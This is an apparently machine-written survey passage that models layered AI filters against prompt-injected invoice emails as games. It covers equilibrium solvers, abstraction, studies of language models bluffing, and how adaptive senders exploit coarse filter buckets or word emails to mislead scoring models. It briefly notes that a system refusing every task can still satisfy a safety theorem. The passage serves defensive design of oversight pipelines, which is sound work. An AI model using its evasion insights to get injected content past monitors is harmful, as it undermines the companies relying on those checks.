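Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, considers a tree of components in which each parent oversees its children. A joint step requires every child's agreement and must satisfy the parent's condition on their combined state. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorem: the whole tree meets the specification at the top if each component at the bottom meets its own specification, each parent's condition still holds after every move that the parent or its children can make, and the parents' specifications fit together.

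In one of the paper's examples, once an agent can act alone, only the parent's condition limits total spending. Two agents share a budget of 10, and a supervisor signs off only on totals of up to 5. One agent spends 2, and the supervisor signs off on this and lets the other agent act alone. The second agent then spends 6. The parent allows the total of 8 because it is within the budget, although the supervisor would have refused it.

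A system that refuses every task can also satisfy the theorem, so Gopinath treats usefulness as a separate requirement. The theorem covers a mathematical model, so applying it to real software requires proof that the software matches the model. Gopinath proposes a network of proof checkers to do this at runtime but hasn't built one. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a method for verifying multi-agent systems of every shape.

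### Building a game from smaller games

Contracts and proofs concern what components are allowed to do. Open games address a related question about predictions, whether we can build a model of a large game from models of its parts. The standard game tree doesn't allow this, because adding a stage can change what every player should do.

*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) splits a game into an arena and the players' preferences. The arena specifies the possible moves, what information reaches each player and how payoffs flow back. Arenas can be joined end to end or side by side, like the stages of a pipeline. A selection function represents each player's preferences by picking out the best strategies, usually those with the highest payoff.

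The paper shows how to translate any game tree with information sets into this form and proves that the translation has the same Nash equilibria. To represent an information set, the translation copies one decision to every point in the set.

Preferences don't combine as freely as arenas. The method can join games in sequence or in parallel, but it has no general rule for combining preferences when two players become one. In one of the paper's examples, two players always receive the same payoff and are at an equilibrium where neither can gain by changing its move alone. If a single player controls both moves, that outcome is no longer an equilibrium, because the player can do better by changing both at once. Similarly, the two filters stuck at a 55.6% catch rate could do better if one team set both.

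Capucci and colleagues therefore build the whole arena before adding the preferences. An engineer who inserts a stage into the invoice pipeline can reuse the existing arenas, but still has to find the equilibrium of the whole game.

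## Can these games be solved, and do language models play as the solutions assume?

A computer can solve the two-filter invoice game instantly, because its tree has only 39 points. Longer chains are harder because the tree grows by multiplication. Suppose there are $n$ filters, each of which gets one of $s$ signal levels and can either block an item or pass it in one of $c$ ways, such as with or without a warning label. Each filter multiplies the number of open branches by $sc$, and the whole tree has

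$$1+2(2s+1)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(sc)^k+2(sc)^n$$

points. The table gives the totals for five filters.

| Signal levels | Ways to pass an item | Points in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 375 |
| 2 | 2 | 5,459 |
| 10 | 1 | 666,663 |
| 10 | 2 | 13,473,683 |
| 100 | 1 | About 61 billion |

The sender still has only two options here, harmful or harmless. Every further kind of attack adds another set of branches.

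### Three ways to find an equilibrium

Suppose the five filters each have two signal levels and forward every signal, so the company plays as one player with perfect recall. It has 62 information sets, so it has $2^{62}$ complete plans, or about 4.6 quintillion. The sequence form avoids listing these plans by using only 125 numbers, one for each sequence of the company's own actions. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (2020) defines each number as the product of the probabilities of the actions in its sequence. If the input filter passes 60% of the emails it flags, and the handoff filter passes half of those, the number for "pass, pass" is 0.3.

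As *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) sets out, the numbers $x$ have to satisfy

$$x[\varnothing]=1,\qquad \sum_{a}x[(I,a)]=x[\sigma(I)]$$

at every information set $I$, where $\sigma(I)$ is the sequence that leads there. Whatever probability flows into an information set must flow out through its actions. If $y$ is the sender's list of numbers and the matrix $A$ combines the payoffs with the chance probabilities, the company's expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. When the two sides' payoffs are opposed, finding the $x$ with the best worst case is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that this takes polynomial time, but that the problem is hard for more players or for payoffs that aren't opposed.

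The sequence form can also rule out some of the implausible equilibria that Nash equilibrium allows. A proper equilibrium requires mistakes that lose more payoff to be much rarer than those that lose less. Checking this directly means considering every ranking of a player's actions. Ten actions have about 3.6 million rankings, and *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) replaces these with 100 extra variables.

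Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) needs less memory and improves a strategy over many rounds:

1. Start with any strategy, such as choosing uniformly at random.
2. At each information set, work out how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy. Weight each point by the probability that chance and the other players lead there.
3. Add the result to a running total for that action, called its regret.
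4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their regrets, treating negative ones as zero.
5. At the end, output the average of the strategies from all rounds.

If the handoff filter's regrets after an alarm are 3 for blocking and 1 for passing, it blocks 75% of its alarms in the next round. The strategies must be averaged over the rounds because they can cycle. For example, if a company mostly checks text, senders switch to images, and the company then has to switch its checks to images too. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives a bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so ten times the precision can take a hundred times as many rounds. Memory grows only with the number of information sets times the number of actions, according to *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013).

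One way to solve a game is to start with a few plans and repeatedly add each side's best reply. In the earlier example, two filters with a shared draw can check for two of three kinds of harm. If they start by checking for false bank details and duplicates, the sender's best reply is a leak. The filters then check for leaks and false bank details, and the sender switches to duplicates. Solving the game with these two plans per side gives even odds and a 50% catch rate. The filters' best reply to those odds is to check for leaks and duplicates, and the sender responds with false bank details. With three plans per side, the catch rate is 66.7% and neither side has a better reply, so the process stops at the equilibrium. In large games, developers train a model to find each reply, and the process can then stop too early.

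| Method | Two players with opposed payoffs | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Exact equilibrium in polynomial time | Doesn't apply |
| CFR | Average strategies approach an equilibrium | Only a weaker kind of equilibrium |
| Repeated best responses | Equilibrium, if every reply is exact | Each small game may itself be hard to solve |

The guarantees for linear programming and CFR also require perfect recall. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) explains that the weaker equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by leaving the joint plan before learning its own part. However, the plan may link the players' moves in ways that independent players can't reproduce. Methods can still work without a guarantee. *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Ganzfried, 2020) compares CFR with fictitious play, in which each player responds to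 the others' average past behaviour. Neither is certain to converge with more than two players, but fictitious play came closer to equilibrium across a range of games.

The guarantees don't cover most realistic pipelines. Wrongful blocks mean the payoffs aren't opposed, and separate owners add players. Filters with private signals form a team without perfect recall, which makes even planning against one sender NP-complete. Small cases are still solvable, and anyone can check a proposed solution by computing its exploitability, the average amount players could gain by switching to their best replies. An equilibrium has an exploitability of zero.

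### Reducing text to a few signals

A 100-word email written from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take $10^{400}$ forms, so nobody can give each one its own branch in a game tree. Poker has a similar problem, with over $10^{14}$ decision points in one two-player version, according to Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský's *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (2018). The usual remedy is information abstraction, which merges similar information sets into a few buckets, solves the smaller game and applies the result to the original. The player must then act the same way at every information set in a bucket.

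The "alarm" and "quiet" signals in the running example are also buckets, and the cost depends on where the line between them falls. In the earlier example with strong and weak alarms, merging the two kinds of alarm adds 26 to the cost per 10,000 emails, while merging weak alarms with quiet signals adds 290.

A sender who adapts can make the error much larger. Committing to block on just over 5/9 of handoff alarms deterred attacks at a cost of 764. That solution is correct for the abstract game, which puts all harmful emails in one bucket with a 10% miss rate at each filter. Suppose the bucket contains the hard tenth from the earlier example, which each filter misses 82% of the time. A sender who uses only hard emails gets 74% of them through, so every sender attacks and the cost rises to about 147,600.

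Čermák and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with a coarse abstraction, finding where the missing information causes harm, and restoring it there. Their method provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game if that game has two players with opposed interests and perfect recall. In one test, it needed only 0.9% of the original information sets.

Language models can also propose the buckets. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) give a model the rules of a game and ask for a few strategic features, such as how close a poker hand is to the best possible one. The model scores every hand on these features, and a standard clustering method groups the hands by their scores. In two poker endgames with 100 buckets, strategies built this way were up to 62% less exploitable than those built from buckets based on expected hand strength. The method also beat a simple ranking in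 a game that Li and Huang invented, so the model wasn't just recalling advice about poker. For invoices, the features might be "asks for a new account" or "claims prior approval". Unlike a poker hand, however, an email can be worded to mislead the model that scores it.

Li and Huang could calculate exploitability exactly because they knew every hand and every rule. A company can't list every email a sender might write, so it can't calculate its pipeline's exploitability this way. Attacking the pipeline gives only a lower bound, because a better attack may exist.

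### Language models that write the game and the solver

Building the tree is slow work, and language models can now do some of it. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* found that giving a model only worked examples often produced wrong trees when players had imperfect information. In its two-stage method, the model first identifies the information sets and then writes code for the full tree. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. With the best of three GPT models, this method produced correct trees for all 18 games in the main test set. But error messages only catch invalid code. If the model mistakenly gives the handoff filter access to the email, the code will still run, and the solver will return an equilibrium of the wrong game.

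*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn rules and records of play into a program that simulates the game, including functions that estimate hidden information. An agent that planned with these programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Five of the ten games had imperfect information.

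Language models can also improve the solvers. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly rewrote the code for CFR, and the system favoured versions with low exploitability on four small games. On 15 of 18 games, the best version had the lowest exploitability of all the methods compared. Its code was partly overfitted to the four training games, since a stripped-down version did worse on them but slightly better on the others. One of the most important changes was to leave the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average, because early strategies are poor.

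*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that evolves search methods for choosing moves during play. The researchers tested these methods against 15 established ones in over 400 environments, and the method they studied most closely ranked first in all four groups of tests. These rankings measure success against particular opponents, but low exploitability is more useful for a filter, because a sender will look for whichever attack works.

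### Do language models play the equilibrium?

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) compared how seven language models play a bluffing game with the game's exact solution. Each of two players draws a private value from 1 to 6, claims that value or a higher one, and decides how high a claim to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff takes 4 points from the bluffer, and one who challenges an honest claim gives up 2. A bluff corresponds to a harmful email, and a challenge to a block.

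In the equilibrium they found, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and a player with any higher value is honest. Any claim of 3 or more then has a 1/3 chance of being a bluff. Challenging it gains $4\times\tfrac13-2\times\tfrac23=0$ on average, so the opponent is willing to randomise whether to challenge. Players with values of 1 to 3 bluff two-thirds of the time overall.

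The five models with usable answers bluffed at very different rates in these cases, from 11% for GPT-4o-mini to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku's overall rate is close to the equilibrium's, but it bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, while the equilibrium rates are 100%, 100% and 0%. For every language model, a single bluff rate fitted to some of the games predicted the others at least as well as any game-theoretic model did. Some models may still play strategically, since the game may have other equilibria and the models tested are older or smaller than today's best, but the result shows that a pipeline's designer can't assume that they do.

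The wording of the instructions also affected how often GPT-4o-mini bluffed. It bluffed 8% of the time when they described the game as a story about claims and challenges, and about 65% when they gave a formal or minimal description. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time with all three wordings.

The study's first version reported that models converged to an equilibrium bluff rate of 34%, but that rate came from payoffs the program didn't use. A limit on answer length had also caused some models to return nothing, and the program recorded each empty answer as a fixed move. These moves made up 99.5% of Kimi K2's data in this game. A pipeline that treats a filter's empty answer as "pass" could produce similarly misleading statistics.

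*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, each built on one of six simple two-player games. Models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. This figure does not measure equilibrium play, which conflicts with maximizing total payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the stories based on that game, both sides cooperated 98% of the time with Claude 4.5 Opus and 2% of the time with Grok 4.1 Fast. Given only the payoffs, without the stories, models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average.

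Many models can evidently find the equilibrium of a simple game when the prompt looks like a game. A model that cooperates when the game is presented as a story may be reasoning badly or giving weight to the other player's payoff, and its choice alone doesn't show which. Either way, a model in a pipeline receives emails and summaries instead of a payoff table, so its behaviour in games with explicit payoffs is weak evidence of how it will behave in a pipeline.

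### When better actions are only more likely

Quantal response equilibrium drops the assumption that players always choose their best action. In its usual form, a player chooses action $a$, with expected payoff $U(a)$, with probability

$$\sigma(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda U(a')}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as $\lambda$ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. At a harm rate of 1%, passing an email after a handoff alarm leads to an average loss of 0.38 and blocking it leads to 0.98, so a perfectly rational filter never blocks it. With $\lambda=1$ the filter blocks 35% of these emails, which raises the pipeline's loss from 695 to 797, and with $\lambda=5$ it blocks about 5%.

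Small mistakes by the sender can matter much more. Under the 5/9 rule, harmful and harmless emails give the sender almost the same payoff, so a quantal-response sender chooses almost evenly between them. Nearly half of its emails are then harmful, and the company's cost rises from 764 to about 5,400. If the company blocks on every alarm, the sender loses about 0.04 on average from a harmful email. With $\lambda=100$, only 1.5% of emails are then harmful and the cost is about 990. Blocking on every alarm therefore helps protect the company against the sender's mistakes, although it looked wasteful against a perfect sender.

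Quantal response is more useful for this kind of stress test than for describing language models. In the bluffing study, it predicted choices less well than a single fitted bluff rate, but it was at a disadvantage because the fitted quantal response model still used the mistaken payoffs from the study's first version. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also warn that $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the payoffs and on how randomly the language model samples its words, so a value from one game can't be used in another.

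*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) treats the prompt as the player's choice. Each side picks the prompt that works best given the other's, and the language model turns it into actions. Against a fixed opponent, the best prompt can do no better than the best strategy, and may do worse, because some strategies may not correspond to any prompt.

This suits a pipeline well because the company can measure how often the handoff filter blocks under each prompt or threshold, enter those rates in the tree as chance moves, and treat its own choice of setting as the strategic move. The filter then doesn't need to reason its way to an equilibrium. If one prompt blocks 10% of alarms and another blocks 60%, using the second for about 91% of emails gives the 5/9 rate. The measured rates hold only for the wording and the kind of email the company tested.

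### The objection to toy games

We may learn little about deployed agents even from a correctly solved game, because these agents write free text, use tools, remember earlier tasks and interact with agents that other people run. Funders have taken this objection seriously. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, announced in 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK research agency ARIA, supports work on large groups of agents that different parties deploy.

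The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes "toy systems", including classical games such as repeated matrix games and simple auctions, unless applicants have a credible method for extending the results to language-using agents with tools and memory in realistic environments. The invoice game would probably fail that test. It would also be out of scope because one company controls all the filters and because the attack is a prompt injection, though the foundation says it excludes some topics simply because they are being pursued elsewhere.

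The exclusion covers only games without a method of extension, and it reflects one fund's priorities rather than evidence that small models are wrong. But the objection is right about numbers, because the 5/9 blocking rate depends on a penalty of 1/19 that nobody has measured, so no company should copy that rate.

Small models are better at exposing a mechanism and identifying what to measure. The two-filter calculation predicts that the handoff filter's alarms aren't worth acting on. An engineer could check this by running that filter on emails the input filter has passed, but might not know to do so without the model. The prediction can fail, for example if the handoff filter is much better at catching the emails the input filter misses.

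### Which numbers exist

Some of the running example's parameters have rough counterparts in published measurements, and others have none.

| Parameter | Value in the example | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter's catch rate | 90% | 89% of dangerous commands, for Claude Code's auto mode | Planted instructions in real email |
| Input filter's false-alarm rate | 5% | 1.3% and 6.4%, for two filters on medical questions | Ordinary business traffic |
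| Handoff filter's error rates | Same as the input filter's | A judge's catch rate for accidental errors fell from 72% to 51% along a chain | Planted instructions, with false alarms |
| Overlap between misses | None | Phi of 0.43 for two model judges and 0.01 for rules and a judge | Filters at different stages of one chain |
| Warnings that survive a summary | 80% | Summarisers lost the meaning of "unverified" in 10–13% of outputs | A filter's own warnings |
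| Share of harmful items | 1% | None known | Any estimate from real traffic |
| Sender's gain and penalty | 1 and 1/19 | None known | What senders earn, lose and learn |
| Cost of a miss relative to a wrongful block | 20 to 1 | None known | The company's own estimate |

Only the auto mode figure concerns a product in ordinary use, and it comes from a test with planted commands. The other measurements come from test sets or experimental chains.

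A company could fill in most of the first five rows by sending planted emails through its whole pipeline and recording every filter's signal, including on items that an earlier filter would have blocked. If the input filter misses 10% of 1,000 planted emails, the company gets about 100 cases on which to test the handoff filter, enough to estimate a catch rate near 90% to within about 6 percentage points. With 10,000 honest emails, it could estimate a false-alarm rate near 5% to within half a percentage point. The sender's side is harder to measure, because planted emails don't show how many people would try to get one through.
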